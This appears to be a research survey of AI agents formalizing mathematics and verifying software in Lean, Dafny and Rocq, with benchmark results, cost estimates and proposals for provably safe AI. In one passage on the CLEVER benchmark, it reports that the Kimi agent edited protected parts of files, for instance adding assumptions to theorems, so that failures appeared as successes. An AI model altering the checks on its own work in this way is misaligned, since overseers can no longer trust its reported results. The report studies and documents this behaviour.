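The three runs proved all seven target theorems, and 258 lemmas and theorems in total, for about $1,070. Zhang and colleagues also gave both papers to Harmonic's Aristotle, which includes a model fine-tuned for proof search. It failed on both after tens of hours. This is one comparison by LeanMarathon's developers, and Aristotle worked as a single agent while LeanMarathon divided the job among many. The result is weak evidence about fine-tuning for proof, but it suggests that such training is not enough to formalize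 a whole paper.

No published project of this size relies on a specialised prover alone. Gauss comes closest, having formalized one of LeanMarathon's seven theorems in about 4,000 lines. But Math Inc. has not disclosed how Gauss works, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on a general model.

The agents in these projects chose between published proofs, split them into lemmas, noticed when another agent's statement was false, and kept large amounts of code compiling. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, for example, an agent had to work out that a file had failed because two unrelated things in Mathlib are both called `Gamma`. Much of this work is unlike the proving that specialised provers practise. It draws on reading mathematics and on ordinary software engineering, which general models learn from broad text and code.

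A specialised prover seems better suited to proving lemmas whose statements are already fixed, but the lemmas can be large. In the Fermat proof, the average card took about 440 lines and 18 smaller lemmas. LeanMarathon's lemmas and theorems are smaller, at roughly 90 lines each, and its Workers have no access to the paper. Using a specialised prover for the Workers' role and GPT-5.5 for the other three would show how much of the proving needs a general model. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and Aristotle's failure is weak evidence about it because Aristotle also had to do the planning.

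## How good were the forecasts of routine formalization, and what do current ones imply?

When Armstrong finished his first large formalization in April 2026, he did not expect to be formalizing his own research papers by the end of the year, but he was doing so by September. Most forecasts that gave dates for progress in formalization also put it too late, and the exceptions came from people unusually optimistic about AI.

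### Forecasts and what happened

The boldest early forecast came from Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, who predicted in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. He thought the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician through autoformalization. He wanted one system to learn to translate and prove together, because better translation would supply more statements to practise on, and better proving would fill larger gaps in informal arguments. AlphaProof later used part of this design in training, with Gemini as the translator.

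In the spring of 2026, Szegedy, by then at Math Inc., made a shorter-range forecast in Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. He said that AI would become superhuman at mathematics that year, meaning that it would solve problems people can't. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short note. By Szegedy's definition, this made his forecast right. The deadline for his forecast about general reasoning is 2029.

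In the same article, Kevin Buzzard said he had seen no AI advance that would help his own work, but conceded that in five years a tool might deal with Fermat's Last Theorem quickly. In April, Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, told a workshop he was still confident of reducing the theorem to results from the 1980s by 2029, as his grant proposal had promised, but could not see a path to formalizing all of it by then. He added that AI optimists would say it would all be done within a year, and the agents finished in August.

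Justin Asher's 2024 essay, *The need for an autoformalizer*, is harder to score. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) describes it as a speculative argument for a system that would translate mathematics into Lean, and eventually for a formal version of the whole literature. Its general direction was right, at a time when formalizing one serious theorem took people years.

Forecasting sites have little on routine formalization. Traders on one prediction market have put a 60 per cent chance on most mathematicians relying on proof assistants before the end of 2040. That outcome depends partly on habits, since a mathematician can choose not to use Lean however good the tools become.

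### What the slow forecasts assumed

When Buzzard wrote his grant proposal in 2023, the internet held billions of lines of Python but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of English statements paired with Lean translations. He concluded that autoformalization lacked key ingredients. Autoformalization worked by 2026 even though both shortages remained. His reasoning makes sense for a translator trained specially for Lean, but it did not account for how much a general model could carry over from other code and mathematics.

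Szegedy, the optimist, made a related mistake. He thought a system could hardly learn to program from natural-language descriptions alone, because it would get no signal when a program did the wrong thing. He therefore proposed starting with mathematics. But general models learned to write ordinary code much earlier than they learned to formalize research papers.

By April 2026 Buzzard was taking general models into account. He told the workshop that Meta had used 13,000 Claude Opus agents to formalize a 700-page textbook in a week, but he had doubts about definitions. Companies had chosen theorems whose definitions were already in Mathlib or took a few lines to write, whereas the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs elaborate objects that Mathlib lacked. He had asked an AI to define one of them, Hilbert modular forms. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third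 nearly right, and by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. He challenged the field to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof fills a 150-page paper.

The agents partly avoided this obstacle by proving only as much of Mazur's theorem as they needed. Buzzard was wrong about how soon a proof of Fermat would arrive, but less clearly wrong about definitions, since the ones the agents wrote are often too narrow for anyone else to use. He also could not have foreseen the effect of better coordination. The same models had failed before the team moved them to the Prove2Me platform, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

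The 2023 forecast missed the growth of general models, but the 2026 forecasts only underestimated its speed. Progress may have been faster than expected partly because mathematics is unusually easy to grade automatically. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes progress that at times exceeded almost all forecasters' reasonable expectations to this ease of grading, which let developers train reasoning models on large amounts of mathematics. *Accelerating mathematics*, an essay on AI and proof assistants, instead argues that the evidence favored leaving technology companies to improve their general models over training a model specifically on mathematics. Both could be true, since a company can train a general model on a lot of mathematics. These accounts are the recollections of a few people, though, and people who were surprised are more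 likely to write about it.

### The arithmetic of ten billion lines

Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, has proposed a Mathematics Autoformalization Project to formalize all known mathematics. Asher, who supports it, reports that Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project and wants universities, AI laboratories, philanthropists and governments to coordinate the work. Lichtman estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. The Fermat run gives a rough idea of the cost:

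```
10 billion lines ÷ 13 million lines     ≈ 770 projects the size of Fermat
770 × 6 billion tokens                  ≈ 4.6 trillion tokens of output
4.6 trillion × $50 per million tokens   ≈ $230 million
770 × 11 days                           ≈ 23 years for one team of agents
```

The price used here is the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, which The Next Web also uses. Twenty-three teams could finish in a year for little more than the $200 million that the start-up Axiom raised in a funding round in March 2026.

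This extrapolation could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, partly because the number of lines per page varies greatly between projects. The page count for Fermat is Buzzard's estimate for the full proof.

| Project | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook | 700 | 130,000 | about 190 |
| Armstrong's paper on diffusion | 145 | 270,000 | about 1,900 |
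| Stacks Project (algebraic geometry) | 7,500 | 16 million | about 2,100 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2,000 to 3,000 | 13 million | 4,300 to 6,500 |

Ten billion lines would cover about 54 million pages at the textbook's rate but only about two million at Fermat's.

The token count is just as uncertain. The Fermat agents wrote about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof. Meta's Atlas project, which formalized 26 textbooks, used 183 billion tokens for about 630,000 lines, or about 290,000 per line, according to Machine Heart's *How Meta’s AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens*. Most of the difference probably comes from text that the agents read, which the Fermat figure leaves out. The $230 million figure therefore omits the cost of that reading, which may be a large part of the total. It also omits the cost of having people check the statements.

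Sharing prerequisites would lower the total. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Asher notes that one Lean version of the disproof, which assumed two results from class field theory (a branch of number theory), took about 33,000 lines. The version that assumed nothing took 1.2 million lines. A common library would need to contain class field theory only once.

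But compiling and checking would become harder. After the Fermat proof is built, Comparator takes another 15 hours to check it on a single core. If build and checking times grew in proportion to the number of lines, ten billion lines would take about six months to build and another 16 months to check. Asher concludes that Lean would need features it lacks, including distributed builds and parallel checking.

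### Should anyone formalize everything now?

Asher argues that work should start soon because machines will produce more mathematics than people can read, and they can build reliably only on formalized mathematics. At present, each group formalizes its own prerequisites in incompatible forms, and most of this work never reaches Mathlib. Asher would rather do this work once, for a public library that defines each concept a single time and links every formal statement to its informal source.

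In October 2026, seven prominent Lean users replied to calls of this kind in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support the goal, but think that a hurried version would waste money and probably do lasting damage, and they call a bad formalization of known results "worse than no formalization at all". They argue that nobody seriously doubted most of the theorems AI companies have formalized, so the code is valuable only if mathematicians can use it for something else. Their main example is sphere packing, where Math Inc. in February formalized results that volunteers were already working on. The volunteers tried to clean up the generated code for the eight-dimensional case, then found it easier to discard it and start again, with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either.

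They estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner, according to Alonso's (2026) summary of their proposals in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*. They want support for Mathlib and for newer projects such as Tau Ceti, a library that AI writes and other AIs review adversarially. They also want a non-profit platform on which mathematicians control the tools. Their standards include avoiding duplication, proving general versions of theorems and publishing openly, most of which Asher also wants.

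The disagreement is about whether a bad first version does harm. The sphere-packing case is evidence that such a version can be useless, but also that people can replace it, and replacing it takes less work as models improve. Avigad and colleagues' stronger point is that once a company has the publicity for being first, fewer people may want to do or fund the careful version. Buzzard has continued his Fermat project regardless, but he already had a grant.

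Axiom's release of the Stacks Project in November is an early test of whether formalizations produced quickly can also be reused. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the code as a single library that people and AI agents can import, with permanent tags connecting each Lean declaration to the original text. In principle, this answers the main complaint about the Fermat code, but whether it does in practice depends on whether number theorists and geometers start building on it.

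### What people expect to follow

One expectation is that checking a proof will become cheap. According to NYU, formalizing a single page can take an expert anywhere from a day to several weeks. Formalizing Meta's 700-page textbook cost about $100,000 in March 2026, or roughly $140 a page, and at list price the Fermat run comes to between $100 and $150. Formalization has also become easier. Liehr and colleagues had to design special workflows when they began formalizing their papers in February and March. By November they considered these largely unnecessary, and they now offer basic prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib.

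Authors may not formally check their proofs even when doing so is easy. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, about half were unverified, according to Liu. Within days, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Either formalizing them all was still too much work, or nobody required it before release.

If proofs are easy to produce, the scarce work becomes choosing and reading statements. In the benchmark AutoformBench, mathematicians already write and audit every statement, and agents do the proofs. Mathlib's queue is further evidence, with around 3,000 open submissions by The Next Web's count, more than 600 of them in active review. Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Avigad and colleagues also found that many of the formal statements in OpenAI's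 October release differ from their English versions in subtle or significant ways.

AI may take over some of the reading too. After the Fermat run, Buzzard had an agent pick out every line that was not part of a definition or proof, which left him about 100 lines to inspect by hand. He was checking for cheating, which is much easier than judging whether a definition is the right one. Tau Ceti's reviewing agents will have to judge definitions, so their record will be better evidence on whether human reading stays scarce.

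The third expectation is that mathematics will gain a large store of checked training data. That store already exists. The Lean code for Fermat, the Stacks Project and the Riemann hypothesis comes to about 46 million lines, some 18 times the size of Mathlib. There is less evidence that it will make models much better. Small provers have improved by training on proofs they wrote themselves, and Szegedy's feedback loop depends on the same effect. But general models learned to formalize research mathematics when only a few million lines of Lean existed, so a shortage of Lean evidently did not hold them back. Much of the new code is also repetitive, and models wrote most of it, so training on it may add little to what the next models can already do. Asher expects models to use such a library mainly by searching it while they work, in which case good organization would matter more than the number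 of lines.

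## Can software be proved correct without a strong general coding model?

Proof assistants can check theorems about programs as well as mathematics. A test shows that a program works on the inputs tried, while a proof covers every input the theorem allows. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs much cheaper, and he would rather have an AI prove its own code correct than have people review it.

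Verified software consists of a specification, a program and a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, define a specification as a function's signature (its name and its input and output types) together with preconditions and postconditions. Preconditions restrict the inputs, and postconditions state what must be true of the result. The program is the code that runs, and the proof shows that the program meets the postconditions on every input that satisfies the preconditions. A strong general model can now write all three parts, but they depend on general ability to different degrees.

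### The largest number in an array

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method finds the largest number in an array:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
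  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array is not empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that no element is larger than the result, `m`. The body goes through the array and keeps the largest number so far.

Dafny accepts this method, but the specification is too weak. If a programmer added `m := m + 1;` after the loop, the method would return 9 for the array 3, 8, 5, and Dafny would accept that too, because no element is larger than 9. The specification also has to require that the result is in the array:

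```dafny
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

With this line, Dafny rejects the altered method. It also rejects the original, correct one until the programmer adds a matching line to the loop:

```dafny
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
```

A loop invariant is a statement that holds each time the program tests whether to continue the loop. The verifier cannot run the loop for every possible array, so it reasons by induction. It checks that the invariants hold at the start, when `i` is 1, and that one pass through the loop preserves them. It then checks that the postconditions follow from the invariants when the loop stops. At that point `i` equals the length of the array, so "no element before position `i` is larger than `m`" covers every element.

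The verifier ignores everything else the loop does to `m` and `i`. If the programmer deletes the second invariant, nothing connects `m` to the array after the loop, and Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition, even though the program is still correct. Choosing an invariant is therefore the same problem as choosing which claim to prove by induction, and provers without a language model tend to stall on it. Choosing one is easy for this loop but much harder for a loop that rebalances a tree or decompresses a file.

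### Who writes the proof in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny turns each of its checks into a logical formula called a verification condition and sends it to an SMT solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs. The programmer writes the invariants, and sometimes an intermediate assertion, and the solver finds the rest of the proof. But users have to trust the solver and the code that translates programs into formulas, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

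In Lean, somebody has to write the proof. The program below takes a starting number `m` and a list and returns the largest number among them. The theorem states that the result is at least `m`.

```lean
def maxFrom (m : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => m
  | x :: xs => maxFrom (max m x) xs

theorem le_maxFrom (m : Int) (xs : List Int) : m ≤ maxFrom m xs := by
  induction xs generalizing m with
  | nil => exact Int.le_refl m
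  | cons x xs ih => exact Int.le_trans (Int.le_max_left m x) (ih (max m x))
```

The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list, the result is `m` itself. Otherwise the program replaces `m` with the larger of `m` and the first element `x`, then continues with the rest of the list. The last line of the proof combines two facts: `m` is at most this new number, and the new number is at most the final result. The second fact comes from the induction hypothesis, `ih`. Adding `generalizing m` makes `ih` apply to every starting number, which serves the same purpose as the invariant in Dafny. Without it, `ih` would cover only the original `m` and the proof would fail.

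This is only a small part of the specification, which also requires proofs that the result is at least as large as each number supplied and is one of them. Lean's newer tactics, such as `grind`, can find many short proofs like this one, so the difference from Dafny is smaller than it used to be.

### What general models could do in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues coined the word vericoding for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy, and used language models to translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They removed the programs and proofs and asked nine general models to write them. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's errors after each one.

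| Language | Best single model (%) | Solved by at least one of nine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2 |
| Verus | 30.9 (GPT-5) | 44.3 |
| Lean | 17.9 (GPT-5) | 26.8 |

The models wrote programs easily and struggled with proofs, so it makes sense that they did best where a solver does most of the proving. Verus is harder partly because Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a proof has to show that no calculation overflows. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did badly in Lean because their Lean training was mostly mathematics. The models also saw the remaining goals five times per problem, while a person writing Lean sees them constantly.

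Two other results bear on whether a prover needs general ability. On 157 of the tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave the models an English description as well as the formal specification. This did not significantly improve the results, so English may add little once a good specification exists. They also ran the models on DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with the invariants and assertions removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an overview of such benchmarks, classifies this task as annotation completion. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, restored enough annotations for Dafny to verify 68 per cent of the programs. By September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89 per cent, and nearly every program was solved by at least one model.

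These scores are now out of date, especially for Lean.

### Specialised provers and general models on the same tasks

The largest recent gain came from EasyProver, a harness that runs a general model, Claude Fable 5, with no further training. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. An agent can hand a lemma to another agent with a fresh context, and that agent can delegate in turn. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. Agents can also try many tactics on a goal at once.

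The table shows results on four Lean benchmarks. VERINA and CLEVER contain small programming exercises, AlgoVeri contains classical algorithms, and NTP4VC contains verification conditions from existing verification projects. Goedel-Code-Prover is a specialised prover trained to split a goal about a program into lemmas that Lean can check.

| System | VERINA, 189 tasks (%) | CLEVER, 161 tasks (%) | AlgoVeri, 77 tasks (%) | NTP4VC, 600 tasks (%) |
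|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, many attempts | 11–20 | 11–24 | 5–18 | 0–2 |
| Specialised provers, many attempts | 16–24 | 23–26 | 19–23 | 2–3 |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 69 | 54 | 62 | – |
| EasyProver (proved or refuted) | 100 | 79 | 100 | 99.5 |

"Many attempts" means 128 per task on the first three benchmarks and eight on NTP4VC. With that many attempts, specialised provers did slightly better than general models, but neither did well. Training Goedel-Code-Prover to split goals then more than doubled the best of those scores. On CLEVER, it worked on programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked. Two commercial systems have higher reported scores on VERINA. Harmonic's Aristotle proved 85 per cent of the tasks, and Aleph's developers report 100 per cent.

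EasyProver beat Goedel-Code-Prover on all three benchmarks that both attempted, but the comparison is loose. EasyProver's successes include refutations as well as proofs (9 of its 597 successes on NTP4VC are refutations), and only 143 of the CLEVER tasks could be translated to its version of Lean. Fable 5 is also much newer than the general models in the top row. Ganguly and colleagues did not run Fable 5 with Lean but without their harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the harness.

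In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report a closer comparison from an earlier experiment in which each prover had to prove existing programs correct. They counted only tasks whose specification and program they had found to be sound.

| Prover | CLEVER, 32 tasks | VERINA, 183 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent (Claude Code with extra tools) | 32 | 159 |
| Claude Code with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
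| Aristotle | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover, 72B | 7 | 34 |
| `grind`, a Lean tactic with no neural network | 5 | 33 |
| LeanHammer | 4 | 13 |

Kimina-Prover, which was trained to write formal proofs, barely outperformed a tactic that uses no neural network. But it had to write each proof in one go, while the agents could read Lean's errors and try again. Sosso and colleagues think it might improve substantially with the same feedback. Aristotle, which includes a model trained for proof search, came close to Claude Code. These results are therefore clearer evidence for feedback than for general models.

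Ganguly and colleagues built harder tasks because their system had nearly run out of existing ones. An agent wrote Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, and a conventional tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. They kept only the 2,045 of 2,356 solutions whose Rust and Lean versions gave the same outputs on test inputs. Another agent wrote statements about each program. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84 per cent of the statements about edge cases but only 31 per cent of those setting out an explicit contract for the program.

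These proofs are hard because they concern a program as a computer would run it. Unlike a textbook algorithm, the translated program adds 32-bit numbers, and the addition fails if the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the proof has to show that it always fits. Every array access needs a similar argument, and every loop needs an invariant. The statements were new, so Fable 5 cannot have memorized proofs of them. Some of the 943 statements it left unresolved may be false.

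### Proved correct, but against the wrong specification

Benchmarks like these usually supply the specification, but in VeriBench and CLEVER's full test the model has to write it. In each of VeriBench's 113 tasks, the model receives a Python program and its documentation and has to produce the Lean program, its specification and the proofs. In CLEVER's full test, the model writes a formal specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

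Sosso and colleagues ran the full test with three agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5, an open model. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

Most of these errors, 48 of the 80, were slips in writing Lean. The most common was writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". Suppose a function should keep the even numbers in a list. The author means that if a number in the list is even, then it is in the output. The faulty version requires every number in the list to be even and in the output, which is impossible for the list 1, 2 because 1 is odd. Twelve more errors came from Lean grouping a formula differently than its author intended, and another 21 came from misreading the English description.

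The agents often proved a program correct even when its specification was wrong. Eighty-one tasks were flawed, including one with a fault in a helper definition. Claude wrote a program and proved it against the flawed specification in 34 of them. It succeeded most often when the flaw made the specification too weak, as in the array example. By Sosso and colleagues' exploratory count, it succeeded on 13 of 17 such tasks, against 21 of the other 64. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

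Proving two specifications equivalent catches more of these errors, since Claude noticed only about half of the flawed references while proving programs. But this test can also miss errors. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other, so two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent, however different they are. Claude proved two equivalences this way.

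The test also rejects good specifications. For 13 tasks, the English description had more than one sensible reading, and none of the specifications Claude wrote matched the reference. Many of the disagreements were about edge cases, such as whether an empty list counts. Asking Claude to list every admissible reading recovered few of them. As with mathematical papers, sometimes only the author knew the missing information.

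Excluding flawed tasks, general models are good at writing specifications, programs and proofs. Given sound reference specifications, GPT-5.4 proved programs correct in 72 of 78 tasks, Claude in 70 and Kimi in 53, although Kimi had four hours per attempt and the others had one. When the agents wrote their own specifications, Claude produced a valid specification, a correct program and a proof in 96 per cent of feasible tasks, GPT-5.4 in 90 per cent and Kimi in 75 per cent. The agents mostly judged the validity of those specifications themselves, and Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements only for Claude.

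In early runs, Kimi also often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits made failures look like successes, so Sosso and colleagues had to add a check that restored the original text.

Two of CLEVER's tasks are currently impossible because they depend on unsolved mathematical problems. One asks for a function on the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. A beginner can write the program, but nobody can prove that it always finishes because nobody knows whether the sequence always reaches 1.

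### The 123 libraries and seL4

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and recording any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for widely used open-source libraries, using small test programs that each call part of a library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into theorems and proved them.

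According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote proofs in Rocq for 239 test programs from 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks.

The theorems cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few desktop computers use, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover code that the test programs never reach, and they generally don't show that the output is right. For example, a decompression library that produced the same blank page for every file would pass unless the test checked the output.

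Some of the theorems were false at first because the code had bugs. Claude patched the bugs before finishing the proofs, and Anthropic reports that some had gone unnoticed for years. The theorems rule out crashes, memory corruption and failed assertions in a test program, so any bug that blocked a proof could cause one of these. A proof completed after a patch covers only the patched code, so it does not protect anyone still running the old version.

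The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification was one of the great achievements before language models. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Anthropic's page lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked full time for a month, they would have spent little more than one person-year on 239 programs, though some of the components they relied on may have taken longer to build.

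But the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets a detailed specification, which people had to write. The new proofs show that programs do not crash, which is nearly the same specification for every program, and existing fuzz tests supplied the rest. The new proofs are also far longer. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines of Rocq, or about four million for each test program, which is some 20 times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Generating proofs by machine is now cheap enough that their length does not matter much.

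Proofs about compiled code have a large advantage because compiler errors cannot undermine them. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have worked on such proofs for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, for which experts guided leading general models.

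A general model wrote a verified version of zlib in Lean, but the compiled program still had a security bug. kirancodes fuzzed it and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses (*who watches the watchers*). The proofs about zlib were correct, but they did not cover the runtime.

### Which parts a narrow system could do

Writing the proof is the part a narrow system is most likely to handle. The starting point is already formal, a proof checker can check every attempt, and English descriptions made no measurable difference in the one test of their effect. In Dafny and Verus, a solver with no neural network already does most of the proving. The remaining work is finding the invariants and lemmas, and Goedel-Code-Prover suggests that a specialised prover trained for this can do much of it. However, the most successful provers are still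 general models in good harnesses, and nobody has trained a code prover from scratch on formal material alone.

It is harder to judge whether writing the program requires a strong general model. Most benchmark programs are under 100 lines, and a model trained only on code might well manage them. But proving a program correct can involve changing it. Bursuc and colleagues let models rewrite a program to make it easier to prove, and the 123 libraries needed patches to real C code that other people depend on. Both tasks require ordinary programming skill. Galois, a firm that specialises in verification, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code was surprisingly good at proofs but still needed a human "project manager". A narrow system would presumably need at least as much guidance.

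How much understanding a specification requires depends on the property it states. People can write "no crash", "no overflow" or "no access outside the array" once and apply it to any program, so a narrow prover could work from that without understanding what the program is for. A statement of what one particular function should do has to come from somebody who understands its purpose, or from a model that can read the description. The weakest of the three agents in the CLEVER audit produced a valid specification for 87 per cent of tasks over two runs, compared with 98 per cent for Claude. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and modelling the system. In their example, Claude Opus 5.5 formalized part of Anthropic's own software, which led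 to 16 sets of bug fixes, but they point out that this does not establish that the code is correct.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for test programs that needed no patch. Anyone could delete those proofs and give the theorems to a specialised prover with the same computing budget as Claude. Because the programs and specifications would be the same, any difference in results would come from proving alone.

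## Can safety requirements about the real world be written as theorems?

The proofs in the previous section are about programs. A program is already a formal object, so a proof assistant can represent it exactly, given a model of the processor. A patient or a power grid has no ready-made formal description, so somebody has to write one before anyone can prove that an AI system will not harm the patient or damage the grid.

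### Two proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They want AI to write software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, and hardware that runs only such software. Drones and DNA synthesis machines, for example, would operate only with a proof of safety. Neural networks would help find the algorithms and the proofs, but the finished software would generally not be a neural network, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. People would control the specifications, with help from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all tasks.

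*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing an AI system's safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Each part can be weak or strong. The world model, for example, could be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, equations that experts have audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics.

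The certificate usually bounds the chance of harm inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for applying such a result to the real system. If a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, then the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A device that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the rule gives a probability of at least 90 per cent for the year, but if ε is one in ten thousand, the lower bound is almost zero. People have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, because no proof supplies it.

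### An insulin pump, from requirement to theorem

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor and doses insulin through a pump. Too little insulin damages the blood vessels, kidneys and nerves over time, while too much can cause a coma or death. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for such a pump and proves a theorem about it.

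The requirement is short. With the usual clinical limits, in milligrams per decilitre, and with u for the rate at which the pump delivers insulin, it is:

```
70 ≤ glucose(t) ≤ 180      at every time t > 0
 0 ≤ u(t) ≤ u_max          at every time t > 0
```

This is stricter than the international clinical target, which is at least 70 per cent of readings in that range and very little time below it. Even a formula this short is easy to get wrong. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) checks a diabetes simulator against a formula that only requires glucose to stay below an upper limit, so a pump that delivered a fatal overdose of insulin would satisfy it.

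Singh and colleagues represent the patient with a standard model that has three changing quantities: how far glucose is above or below the patient's normal level (G), the effect of insulin on glucose (X), and how far insulin in the blood is above or below its normal level (I). A dash marks a rate of change.

```
G' = −S·G − X·(G + G_normal) + D
X' = −P2·X + P3·I
I' = −n·(I + I_normal) + u/V
```

In the first equation, glucose returns towards normal at a rate set by S, insulin removes it, and meals (D) add it. In the second, the effect of insulin builds up while there is extra insulin in the blood, then fades. In the third, the pump adds insulin, which spreads through a volume V, and the body clears it.

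The theorem then needs assumptions. S, P2, P3 and n differ between patients and over the day, so Singh and colleagues assume only that each stays within a known range. They also assume that meals add glucose no faster than some maximum rate and that glucose starts inside the safe range. The sensor measures only glucose, so the controller must estimate X and I, and they assume that the errors in those estimates stay within fixed bounds.

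When glucose is above the middle of the range, the controller calculates the insulin effect needed, then the blood insulin level that would produce it, and finally the pump rate. Below the middle, it sets the target insulin effect to zero. Singh and colleagues derive six conditions on the settings. One is hard to meet because insulin keeps working after glucose has fallen. If a patient's normal glucose is 100 and it falls to 70, the body raises it by about 0.84 a minute, using the average value of S, while the remaining insulin lowers it by 70 times X. Glucose therefore recovers only if X is below 0.012 by then. The pump cannot remove insulin, and the effect of insulin takes about 28 minutes to halve even after blood insulin has returned to normal. Another condition requires enough insulin to counter the largest meal. Assuming a larger meal requires stronger dosing, which leaves more insulin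 at work when the meal is over. If no settings meet all six conditions, the theorem does not establish whether that pump is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. If one of the controlled quantities reached its limit for the first time, then under the conditions it would already have to be moving back inside.

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Choosing the limits 70 and 180 | medical judgement |
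| Writing the three equations | physiology |
| Setting ranges for S, P2, P3 and n | clinical data |
| Setting the largest meal | knowledge of how patients eat |
| Bounding the errors in the estimates | sensor tests and statistics |
| Designing the controller | control theory |
| Proving the theorem from the six conditions | proof search |
| Finding settings that meet the conditions | calculation |
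| Confirming that a real patient and pump fit the model | measurement |

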